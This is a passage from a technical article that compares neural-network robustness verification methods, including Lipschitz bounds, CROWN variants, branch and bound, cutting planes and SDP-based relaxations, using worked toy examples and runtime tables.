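The intervals describe one particular ball, so they can't be reused for another input. Even for a single input, one can't simply solve for the radius at which the bound reaches zero, as one can with m/K, because the radius affects v and t as well as the factor r in −r‖v‖_q. When the ball grows, the intervals widen, more neurons become unstable, and the lines change.

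Zhang and colleagues find the largest certified radius by binary search, recomputing all the intervals and the margin bound at each radius they try. Seven halvings reduce the search range to less than 1% of its original width. For 10,000 test images, this takes 70,000 complete runs, while the Lipschitz method needs 10,000 forward passes. Checking all nine rival classes adds little computation, since their margins can share the same hidden-layer intervals. Measuring certified accuracy at a single radius takes only one run per image.

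### Cheaper bounds

Nearly all of the computation goes into the hidden-layer intervals, so the obvious way to reduce it is to compute them more crudely. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, known in this field as interval bound propagation (IBP). If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths ρ, its pre-activations have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. A full pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

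Interval arithmetic is loose because it treats neurons as independent. In the toy example at (0, 0), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x₂ = −0.25, and ReLU(x₂) reaches its maximum of 0.25 only when x₂ = 0.25. No input produces both maximums, but interval arithmetic subtracts both from the margin. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

CROWN-IBP, from the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses interval arithmetic for all the hidden layers and runs CROWN's backward pass only from the final layer. This reduces the time from O(m²n³) to O(m·n_out·n²), where n_out is the number of outputs. In the four-layer example, it takes about as long as 11 forward passes instead of 2,000. It also avoids the difficulty with convolutions, because a pass that starts from a small final layer can go back through them with standard operations. The final pass still accounts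 for the dependence between neurons, but its lines are based on wider intervals, so they fit less closely. Zhang and colleagues designed the method mainly for training networks, where a bound has to be quick enough to compute at every step.

Lyu and colleagues instead proposed relaxed CROWN, which stops each backward pass after a fixed number of layers. The algorithm already has linear functions of the input that bound the neurons in that layer, so it substitutes those functions instead of continuing back to the input. In the extreme case, which they call linear bound propagation (LBP), each pass goes back just one layer. The time then grows in proportion to depth instead of depth squared, and the algorithm needs to store only each layer's coefficients for the input. However, LBP still multiplies two large matrices at each layer, so it requires computation on the order of n forward passes.

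LBP loses tightness because it substitutes bounds computed for each neuron separately, before combining their effects. A full backward pass first adds up all the routes by which a neuron affects the quantity of interest, so opposing effects can cancel, and the sign of the total determines which line to use. CROWN-LBP recovers some of the lost tightness by using LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward pass for the output.

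The table lists these methods in order of running time. Lyu and colleagues measured the average time per image on one graphics card, for a normally trained classifier of handwritten digits.

| Method | Hidden-layer intervals | Bound on the margin | Cost in forward passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | interval arithmetic | interval arithmetic | about 2 | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | interval arithmetic | full backward pass | order of n_out | 0.011 |
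| LBP | one layer back | one layer back | order of n | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | one layer back | full backward pass | order of n | 0.032 |
| CROWN | full backward passes | full backward pass | order of mn | 0.25 |

Lyu and colleagues also proved a ranking by tightness that holds when every unstable neuron uses a = 0 for its lower line. CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP, and these are at least as tight as IBP. The condition is needed because interval arithmetic in effect bounds an unstable ReLU below by the constant zero, while a line with a positive slope falls below zero on the left side of the interval. CROWN's usual adaptive rule often picks such a line, so the ranking isn't guaranteed under that rule.

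In the toy example at (0, 0), CROWN gives a bound of 0.5 with a = 0 and 0.25 with a = 1, the same as interval arithmetic. The difference can be much larger in a real network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds and tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, CROWN-IBP with the adaptive rule certified about 14% of the images, while plain interval arithmetic certified 30%. With a = 0, CROWN-IBP certified very slightly more than interval arithmetic. On the ordinarily trained digit classifier, however, the adaptive rule usually gave the tighter bounds.

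## Where does each method lose tightness?

Neither method is always tighter, because they discard different information about the network and the perturbation ball. We can trace each loss of tightness to its cause in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### A steep slope far from the input

Take a network with a single input x whose margin is

ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 5),

and try to certify its prediction at x = 1, where the margin is 1. Between 0 and 5 only the first neuron is on, and the margin has slope 1. Above 5 both neurons are on, and the slope is 11. The margin reaches zero at x = 0, so the prediction holds for every perturbation smaller than 1.

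The exact Lipschitz constant is 11, which certifies a radius of only 1/11, or about 0.09. The layer-product bound is looser. The first weight matrix maps x to (x, x), so its spectral norm is √2. The second is the row (1, 10), with norm √101. Their product is about 14.2, which certifies a radius of about 0.07.

CROWN starts from the pre-activation intervals. For any radius r below 1, the first neuron's interval is [1 − r, 1 + r], so it is always on, and the second's is [−4 − r, −4 + r], so it is always off. Neither neuron needs a relaxation, so CROWN's linear function is the margin itself, x, whose minimum is 1 − r. CROWN therefore certifies every radius below 1, which is the best possible result.

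Most of the Lipschitz bound's looseness, a factor of 11, comes from the steep stretch beyond x = 5, which no perturbation in the ball can reach. Moving that stretch out to x = 5,000 would not change the bound, because the layer product doesn't use the biases.

A local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold inside the ball, avoids this loss. Luo and colleagues describe one such method, Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published with Fast-Lin. Fast-Lip uses the pre-activation intervals to sort the neurons. Neurons that stay on throughout the ball contribute a fixed amount to each entry of the gradient, those that stay off contribute nothing, and the unstable ones might do either. Taking the worst case for each entry gives an upper bound on the slope within the ball. In this example the bound is 1 for any radius below 1, so Fast-Lip does as well as CROWN. But it needs new intervals for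 every ball, so it gives up the main advantage of a global constant.

### Layers whose worst directions do not line up

The rest of the loss, from 11 to 14.2, arises because the layer product treats two different directions as the same. Changing x always moves the first layer's output in the direction (1, 1), but the second layer is most sensitive to changes in the direction (1, 10). The angle between these directions is about 39 degrees, and multiplying 14.2 by its cosine, 0.774, gives back 11.

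Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is exact only if every activation layer maps the most-stretched output of one matrix onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) calls the failure of this condition misalignment. A ReLU layer can improve the alignment a little by switching off neurons that reduce it, but it can't rotate a vector freely. For two random directions in a wide layer, Scaman and Virmaux proved that the best on/off pattern achieves an alignment of only 1/π, or about 0.32. If every layer also had one dominant direction, the product would be too large by a factor of about π per activation layer, or π⁴ ≈ 97 for a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers between them. This is only a rough guide, because directions in trained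 networks aren't independent.

They also measured the total loss of tightness on small networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to fit a function of two inputs. With so few inputs, a grid search can find the steepest slope almost exactly. For a network with four layers, the layer product was 33 and the steepest slope found was 6.6, so the bound was five times too large. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the slope 17.1, so the bound was over 1,100 times too large. Bounding adjacent layers in pairs, which accounts for some of the misalignment, reduced the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still about 144 times the slope.

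### A ball treated as a box

CROWN can lose just as badly. Consider a network with 100 inputs whose margin is

12 − (ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀)),

and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. The attacker does best by spreading the perturbation evenly and raising every input to 0.1. This vector has length √(100 × 0.01) = 1, and it lowers the margin by 100 × 0.1 = 10. The true minimum is therefore 2.

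The Lipschitz calculation gives exactly this number. The first weight matrix is the identity, with spectral norm 1, and the second is a row of a hundred −1s, with norm √100 = 10. The bound is 12 − 10 × 1 = 2. There is no misalignment because the identity stretches every direction equally, and the attacker follows the steepest slope.

For CROWN, each neuron has the interval [−1, 1] and is unstable. All the coefficients are negative, so CROWN replaces every ReLU with its chord, (xᵢ + 1)/2. The resulting linear function is

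12 − 50 − ½(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀).

CROWN's linear lower bound is 12 − 50 = −38 at the centre of the ball, where the true margin is 12. Its coefficient vector has a hundred entries of −½ and therefore length 5, so the bound's minimum over the ball is −38 − 5 = −43. So CROWN fails to certify a prediction that the Lipschitz bound certifies with a single multiplication.

CROWN loses tightness here because it draws each chord from one neuron's interval, without considering the others. Any single input can reach 1, but only if all the others stay at 0. The hundred intervals form a box around the ball, and the box's corners lie at distance √100 = 10 from the centre, while the ball's radius is 1. The chords are exact at those corners, which the attacker can't reach, and too high in between. CROWN does use the real ball in its last step, so the final term is 5 rather than 50, but by then the chords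 have already added 50 to the bound.

With n inputs, the true margin falls by √n, while CROWN's bound falls by n/2 + √n/2. CROWN's drop is therefore (√n + 1)/2 times the true one, which is 5.5 times here and about 28 times for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Chiu and colleagues proved in the SDP-CROWN paper that, for a ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the constant term from the chords can be up to √n times too large. Their method uses the ball directly, which reduces the constant term from 50 to 5 in this example and recovers the exact bound of 2. Searching for better slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't help here because the bound uses no lower lines.

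In their later paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss, meaning that the verifier works with a larger set than the true one. They distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from restricting the choice of linear bounds over that set. Within a single layer, α-CROWN has no functional loss, because one of its lines always attains the exact minimum over the box. The geometric loss also depends on the shape of the set. If the pre-activations fill an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, with semi-axes d, the corners of its bounding box are ‖d‖₂/‖d‖∞ times as far from its centre as the ellipsoid's furthest point. This ratio is 10 for 100 equal semi-axes, but about 1.005 if one has length 1 and the other 99 have length 0.01.

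For the same network, CROWN's bound over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is 12 − 5 − 5 = 2, which is exact. The worst perturbation still has every input at 0.1, but now the ball is a box. CROWN isn't exact for every ℓ∞ ball, though. Its bound was loose at (0, 0) for the network that computes max(x₁, x₂).

The radius matters too, because it determines which neurons are unstable. Suppose the centre moves from the origin to the point where all 100 inputs equal −0.5. The margin there is still 12. Up to an ℓ2 radius r of 0.5, every neuron stays off and CROWN is exact. Beyond that, all 100 neurons become unstable at once, and CROWN's bound becomes 12 − 55(r − 0.5). The Lipschitz bound is 12 − 10r at every radius.

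| ℓ2 radius | True minimum margin | Layer-product bound | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 11.9 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 11.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 2 | −15.5 |

CROWN is tighter up to a radius of about 0.61, and the Lipschitz bound is tighter after that. So the ranking can change with the radius, even for the same network, input and norm.

### A constant in the wrong norm

Most Lipschitz bounds are for the ℓ2 norm, so certifying against ℓ∞ perturbations often means converting an ℓ2 bound, which multiplies the constant by √d for a network with d inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced LipSDP, gives the general rule for other pairs of norms. According to *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), this conversion is the only way to get an ℓ∞ estimate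 from LipSDP.

Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, but its margin is ReLU(x₁), which depends on only one of them. Let x₁ = 0.5 and take an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314. The true minimum margin is 0.5 − 0.0314 ≈ 0.469. CROWN gives the same number because the neuron is active throughout the ball. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, but converting it to an ℓ∞ constant multiplies it by √3072, or about 55.4. The Lipschitz bound is then 0.5 − 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ −1.24, which is negative, so it cannot certify the input.

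The conversion allows for the case where every input affects the margin equally, but in this network 3,071 of the inputs have no effect. If the margin were equally sensitive to all the inputs, the conversion would lose no tightness. Between these extremes, it loosens the bound by a factor between 1 and √d. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) describes converted bounds as loose and not useful in practice.

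Measuring each layer in the ℓ∞ norm from the start avoids the conversion. A layer's constant is then its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for both layers here, and the bound is exact. On other networks, the product of the layer constants can be very loose. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) uses the function |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its true constant is 1, but the largest row sums are 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second, so the product is 2.

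The product has to be this large because it also covers activation functions other than ReLU. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If we keep the weights but replace each ReLU with an absolute value, the network computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2.

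Choosing different weights doesn't help. Huster and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network has an ℓ∞ layer product of k, then along any line parallel to an input axis, the total variation of its slope plus the absolute values of the slope at the two far ends is at most 2k. For |x| this sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product below 2. In a zigzag function whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, each turn adds 2 to the sum. With nine turns the sum is 20, so the product must be at least 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

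Wang and colleagues measured the loss of tightness on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, the ℓ∞ layer product was 579. Checking all the on/off patterns gave an upper bound of 175, and random sampling found an equally steep slope, so the true constant is 175. For a network of eight layers, the product was about 82 million, while a slower method based on semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices) gave an upper bound of 8,327. The layer product was therefore at least about 9,800 times the true constant.

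### How depth affects both methods

Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a pair of neurons can pass a number on unchanged. Stacking k such pairs gives a deep network that only copies its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The layer product gives 2ᵏ, because the first and last weight matrices have spectral norm √2 and each of the k − 1 matrices between them has spectral norm 2. The directions line up perfectly in this network, but the bound is still loose because it allows for both neurons in a pair being on together, which never happens.

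CROWN can lose exactly as much tightness as the layer product. For inputs between −1 and 1, its usual rule gives both neurons in the first pair a lower line of slope 1. The lower bound on the copied number is then x − (1 − x)/2 = 1.5x − 0.5, which falls to −2 when x = −1. Likewise, the upper bound rises to 2. The next pair starts from the interval [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1], and every further pair doubles the interval. After ten pairs, CROWN's interval is [−1024, 1024], the same as the layer product's.

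But CROWN doesn't always lose tightness. If every lower line has slope 0, the lower bound after the first pair is (x − 1)/2, whose minimum is −1, and the interval never grows. For inputs between 4 and 6, no neuron is unstable, and CROWN is exact at any depth. The layer product is 2ᵏ in all these cases.

### What each method discards

The layer-product bound reduces each layer to one number, discarding the biases, the position of the input, the directions in which each layer stretches, and the limits on which neurons can be on together. The resulting loss of tightness is proportional to the radius if the margin falls steadily, and tends to multiply with depth. The number of unstable neurons has no effect on the bound. However, the bound uses the exact size of an ℓ2 ball, and loses little if each layer stretches all directions about equally and the network is nearly as steep around the input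 as anywhere else.

CROWN keeps the weights, their signs and the position of the input, but it relaxes each unstable neuron separately. For a neuron with interval [l, u], the chord overestimates the ReLU by up to u|l|/(u − l). This is 0.5 for [−1, 1] but only 0.09 for [−1, 0.1], so a barely unstable neuron adds little error. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) reduces this error by replacing some unstable ReLUs with linear functions, which need no relaxation. The method selects neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights because they contribute most to the error.

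CROWN loses tightness as the radius grows, and also with depth, because loose bounds in one layer widen the intervals in the next. Under the ℓ2 norm, it also loses tightness from the box, and this loss grows with the number of unstable neurons that share the same limited perturbation. CROWN should therefore do best on small balls with few unstable neurons, especially under the ℓ∞ norm. The layer-product bound is most likely to do well under the ℓ2 norm, when many neurons are unstable and no layer amplifies some directions much more than others.

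## What does extra computation buy?

Researchers have tightened both CROWN and the layer-product bound. Each improvement removes one source of looseness, but requires computation that grows with the number of optimisation steps, the number of cases, or the cube of the number of neurons, depending on the method.

### Searching for better lines: α-CROWN

CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1, and CROWN picks one by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, searches for better slopes by gradient ascent. Each step runs the backward pass, computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to the slopes, and moves them in the direction that raises the bound. It then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. The bound is valid after every step, so the search can stop at any time.

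In the toy network at (2, 2), with an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, one neuron is unstable and the bound is

1 − 0.5·√(a² + (1 − a)²).

CROWN's rule sets a = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. A search over a with a step size of 0.5 lowers a to 0.75 in the first step, which raises the bound to 0.605, and to 0.59 in the second, which raises it to 0.641. The search converges to a = ½, where the bound is 0.646, the true minimum.

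Better slopes also narrow the pre-activation intervals of later layers. In the network that copies its input through pairs of neurons, CROWN's usual rule doubles the interval at every pair. If a is the slope of each neuron's lower bound, the lower bound on the copied number after the first pair is −1 − a. Gradient ascent raises this bound by pushing a towards 0, which keeps the interval at [−1, 1].

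CROWN draws one pair of lines for each neuron and uses it in every later calculation. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), whose *Fastened CROWN* method optimises these lines, pointed out that this isn't necessary. Different lines can be used for different later neurons, which can help because a line that suits one may suit another badly. But if two layers have 1,000 unstable neurons each, using separate first-layer slopes for the lower and upper bounds of each second-layer neuron takes two million slopes.

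Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) give the algorithm step by step in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* and report that each optimisation step takes one full backward pass. Chiu and colleagues used 300 steps in their SDP-CROWN experiments. In the earlier example with 1,024 neurons per layer, a complete CROWN run took about as long as 2,000 forward passes. Recomputing all the intervals at each of 300 steps would therefore take about as long as 600,000 forward passes, not counting the gradients. Keeping the intervals fixed and optimising only the slopes for the nine final margins would reduce this to about 2,700.

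### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Even the best slopes leave a gap, which linear programming helps explain. Over an unstable ReLU's interval, the smallest convex region containing its graph is a triangle, bounded above by the chord and below by the lines of slope 0 and slope 1. A linear programming (LP) verifier constrains each unstable neuron to its triangle and uses a solver to find the smallest margin these constraints allow. It keeps both lower lines, while CROWN must use a single lower line for each neuron.

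α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes by gradient ascent, can produce bounds as tight as the linear program's. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that the best slopes give the same bound when both methods use the same pre-activation intervals. α-CROWN can even beat an LP verifier that takes its intervals from a faster method, because α-CROWN can improve the intervals as well. It also runs on graphics cards, which LP solvers use inefficiently. Lyu and colleagues proved that plain CROWN's formula already gives the linear program's optimum if the program has only one line above and one below each neuron's activation function, and both methods use the same lines throughout.

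Tighter intervals improve the final bound only up to a limit. The tightest intervals the triangle relaxation can give come from solving separate linear programs for each neuron, layer by layer. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can beat the final bound computed from those intervals, however long it runs. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The toy network shows the barrier over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 around (0, 0). The best slope and an LP solver both give a bound of 0.5, while the true minimum is 0.75. At the input (0.25, 0), the triangles allow the first two neurons to output 0.375 and 0.125, although their real outputs are 0.25 and 0. These two errors add up to the 0.25 gap between the bound and the true minimum. For the 100-input network over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, a solver given the exact ball and one triangle per neuron returns −43,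 the same as CROWN.

### Splitting into cases: β-CROWN

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, on and off. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The lower of the two bounds holds for the whole ball. If a case's bound is still negative, the verifier splits that case again.

In the example at (0, 0), splitting the first neuron gives bounds of 0.625 when it is on and 0.75 when it is off, so the overall bound rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Splitting the second neuron in the "on" case also determines whether the third is on or off, because its input has the opposite sign. All three resulting cases have a bound of 0.75, which is exact.

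A plain backward pass can't make full use of a split, because it minimises over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 2), the first neuron is off when x₁ < x₂, and the margin is then x₂ − 1. The minimum of x₂ − 1 over the ball is 0.5, at (2, 1.5), but that point is outside the "off" case because x₁ > x₂. The "on" case has the same problem, so splitting gives only 0.5, which is worse than the 0.646 that α-CROWN reaches without splitting.

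Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* by giving each split a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. In the "off" case, β-CROWN adds β(x₁ − x₂) to the linear function. This term is never positive for inputs in that case, so the sum is still a valid lower bound on their margin. The term is positive for inputs outside the case, so they lower the minimum less. The bound becomes 1 − 0.5·√(β² + (1 − β)²), which is highest at β = ½, where it equals 0.646. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

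The multipliers also help with impossible cases, where no input in the ball satisfies all the conditions. Increasing β can then raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete because, without such multipliers, it can fail to detect impossible cases. They called an LP solver to check for these cases when necessary. Once every unstable neuron is split, the network is linear in each case, and β-CROWN with optimal multipliers gives the exact minimum.

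The number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n unstable neurons, but choosing well which neurons to split can avoid most of them. One common rule is to estimate how much each split would raise the bound and choose the neuron with the highest estimate. Another rule, which takes more computation, is to compute actual bounds for the best few candidates before choosing.

The 100-input network defeats any such rule. Suppose that in some case p neurons are on and m are still unsplit. CROWN's bound in that case is

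12 − m/2 − √(p + m/4),

which is positive only if m is at most 19. Every case therefore needs at least 81 splits, so the proof needs at least 2⁸¹ cases, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. The multipliers don't help because the worst input for each bound already satisfies the conditions of its case.

A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Li and colleagues recommend this for control problems, where the input may have only a few coordinates and a graphics card can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. It doesn't suit images, because halving each coordinate's range once for a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

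In practice, a verifier uses branch and bound only if faster steps fail. Li and colleagues describe a verifier that first tries a PGD attack, then computes a single bound for the whole region, and splits the problem into cases only if neither settles the question. The computation needed therefore varies greatly from input to input. A verifier that runs out of time can still report the lowest bound among its current cases, which is valid for the whole region.

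### Constraints that link neurons: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS

Cutting planes are another way past the barrier. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for every actual input but excludes some points the triangles allow. It can involve several neurons at once, so it can rule out combinations of outputs that separate triangles allow.

In the toy network, the second and third neurons receive x₂ and −x₂, so the difference between their outputs is always x₂. The triangles don't enforce this. At (0, 0), adding the cut "the difference is at most x₂" doesn't by itself improve the bound of 0.5. But after the first neuron is split, the cut raises the bound in the "on" case from 0.625 to 0.75. Proving the exact minimum then takes two cases instead of three.

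GCP-CROWN (2022) and BICCOS (2024) add such cuts to β-CROWN. Each cut gets its own nonnegative multiplier, so the backward pass can include it as it does a split. The extra computation comes from finding useful cuts, which both methods do with a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for problems with yes-or-no variables. BICCOS also infers cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved, since those combinations of on and off neurons need no further checking.

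Cuts don't automatically remove the box loss under the ℓ2 norm. For their 2025 experiments, Chiu and colleagues had to add the ℓ2 ball to the solver's problem, because otherwise it would have found cuts for the surrounding box. They left GCP-CROWN out of the comparison in their 2026 paper because, they said, it can't generate proper cuts for ℓ2 perturbations.

### A tighter global constant: LipSDP

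On the Lipschitz side, LipSDP tightens the global constant with semidefinite programming. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz. The layer product uses only the weaker fact that Δy is no larger than Δz in absolute value. LipSDP uses the inequality

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0,

which also fixes the sign of the change. It gives each neuron a nonnegative weight λᵢ and looks for the smallest K for which

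K²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ 2λᵢ·Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ)

holds for all possible values of the changes. Here Δx and Δf are the changes in the network's input and output. For a real pair of inputs the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖ is at most K‖Δx‖. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which is the kind of constraint that semidefinite programming handles.

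For the network ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 5), weights of 11 and 110 satisfy the condition with K² = 121. LipSDP therefore gives 11, the exact constant, while the layer product gives 14.2. LipSDP removes the loss from misaligned directions in this example, but it can't remove the loss from the steep stretch beyond x = 5, because its condition doesn't depend on the biases or the input's position. It also allows impossible combinations of neurons. For the pair of neurons that copies a number, it allows both to be on together, so it gives a constant of 2, the same as the layer product.

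The matrix in LipSDP's condition grows with the number of neurons, and the solving time grows much faster. A common compromise is to divide the network into two-layer blocks, solve each block separately, and multiply the resulting bounds, which loses some tightness between blocks. LipSDP still needs to run only once per network.

### Local constants

Fast-Lip, the local method by Weng and colleagues, is unaffected by steep regions outside the ball, but it loses some tightness because it takes the worst case for each entry of the gradient separately. In the toy network near (2, 2), the gradient of the margin is (1, 0) when the first neuron is on and (0, 1) when it is off. Each entry can reach 1, so Fast-Lip uses the vector (1, 1), whose length is 1.41, although every actual gradient there has length 1. Dividing the margin of 1 by 1.41 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.71.

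A local constant K holds only in the ball for which it was computed, so the certified radius is the smaller of m/K and the radius of that ball. A larger ball can make more neurons unstable and increase K, so finding the best radius also requires a search that recomputes the pre-activation intervals at every step.

Later methods bound the gradient more precisely. RecurJac (2019) refines the recursion through the layers, and Shi and colleagues (2022) apply linear bound propagation to the gradient itself. The α,β-CROWN software does this by adding the chain-rule calculation to the network as extra operations and bounding their output like any other, as Li and colleagues describe. Sampling gradients inside the ball, as the CLEVER score (2018) does, takes less computation but may miss the steepest point, so CLEVER gives an estimate rather than a certificate.

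The table compares these methods on two of the examples. A lower bound above zero certifies the 100-input network's prediction.

| Method | Certified ℓ2 radius, toy network at (2, 2) | Lower bound, 100-input network, ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 0.31 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 0.50 | 2 |
| Fast-Lip | 0.71 | 2 |
| CROWN | 1.00 | −43 |
| α-CROWN | 1.41 | −43 |
| True value | 1.41 | 2 |

Each method in the list certifies a larger radius than the one before it on the toy network. On the 100-input network, the three Lipschitz methods are exact, but the two CROWN methods fail no matter how long they search for slopes.

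### Keeping the ball: semidefinite relaxations

CROWN fails on the 100-input network because it replaces the ball with a box. Semidefinite relaxations avoid this. They describe a ReLU with input z and output y by three conditions,

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0,

which together are exact. The last one contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The ℓ2 ball is a limit on a sum of squares, so it becomes a simple linear constraint on the matrix's entries. The relaxation therefore accounts for the fact that all the coordinates share one limited perturbation.

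For n neurons, the matrix has about n² entries, and solving the problem takes time roughly proportional to n³, so ten times as many neurons take about a thousand times as long. Each combination of input and rival class requires a separate solve. Chiu and colleagues consider these methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. The methods also require too much computation to find the pre-activation intervals of hidden neurons, so those have to come from a looser method.

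### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass and uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term in each layer's linear bound. In the 100-input network, CROWN replaces the sum of ReLUs with chords of slope ½ and subtracts 50 to make the bound valid over the whole box. To see how much it really needs to subtract, compare −ReLU(xᵢ) with the line −½xᵢ. The difference between them is −½|xᵢ|, so over all the inputs the line is too high by

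½(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₀₀|).

At a corner of the box, every |xᵢ| is 1 and this sum is 50. In the ball of radius 1, the sum is largest when every |xᵢ| is 0.1, where it is 5, so subtracting 5 is enough. The linear bound is now 12 − 5 = 7 at the centre and falls by up to 5 more within the ball, so its minimum is 2, which is also the true minimum.

In general, for a ball of radius ρ around zero, CROWN subtracts ρ times the sum of certain coefficients' absolute values, and SDP-CROWN subtracts ρ times their Euclidean length. With n equal coefficients, CROWN subtracts √n times as much as SDP-CROWN, which is 10 times as much here. If one coefficient is much larger than all the others, the two amounts are nearly the same, so SDP-CROWN gains little.

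When the centre isn't zero, the constant depends on one extra parameter λ > 0 per layer. Every value of λ gives a valid bound, so SDP-CROWN optimises λ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. In the example, the amount to subtract is ½(λ + 25/λ), which is 13 at λ = 1 and reaches its minimum of 5 at λ = 5. A full semidefinite relaxation would need on the order of n² parameters for the same layer.

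SDP-CROWN also needs a ball that contains the pre-activations of each later layer. It computes the radius by multiplying the input radius by the layer-product bound, which is the product of the spectral norms of the layers so far. If that product is 1,000, an input ball of radius 0.1 becomes a ball of radius 100, which is probably too large to help. SDP-CROWN can therefore lose much of its advantage on networks that are not Lipschitz-regularised.

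### Keeping the tilt: affine-image SDP-CROWN

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2026, addresses this weakness. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the axes, but the 2025 method encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Suppose a matrix keeps the length of vectors along the diagonal (1, 1) but shrinks those along (1, −1) by a factor of 100. The unit disc then becomes a thin ellipse along the diagonal. The smallest disc containing this ellipse has radius 1, so it extends 100 times too far in the narrow direction, and the linear bound must hold for all the extra points.

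The new method keeps the tilted shape by requiring the pre-activations to come from some point in the previous layer's ellipsoid. When the input set is an ℓ2 ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones, but multiplying by a weight matrix adds no further error.

The difficulty is again a semidefinite constraint, this time on a large matrix built from the weights. It requires σ to be at least the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and a smaller σ gives a tighter bound. The 2025 method in effect chose σ from the layer's spectral norm and a single multiplier for all the neurons. The new method gives each neuron its own multiplier and bounds the largest eigenvalue by the largest row sum of absolute values, which takes only addition to compute. Rescaling the rows and columns can tighten this bound. For the matrix with rows (4, 1)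 and (1, 1), the plain row sums give 5, while the best rescaling gives 4.30, which is the largest eigenvalue. The method optimises the scaling together with its other variables.

For convolutional layers, most entries of the matrix are zero, because two pixels interact only if some position of the kernel covers both. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each pixel interacts only with pixels in the surrounding 5 × 5 square.

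Affine-image SDP-CROWN also chooses the slopes of its linear bounds freely, whereas the 2025 method takes them from α-CROWN. This matters when the ellipsoid isn't centred at zero, because slopes designed for a box may then not suit the smaller region.

This method uses several parameters per neuron instead of one per layer, and the row sums require the most computation. To reduce the computation, Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted constraint only to the first layer in their experiments on networks without Lipschitz regularisation. When they combine the method with branch and bound, they compute the most demanding term once, before any splitting, and reuse it in every case.

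### Could a cheap method always be tight?

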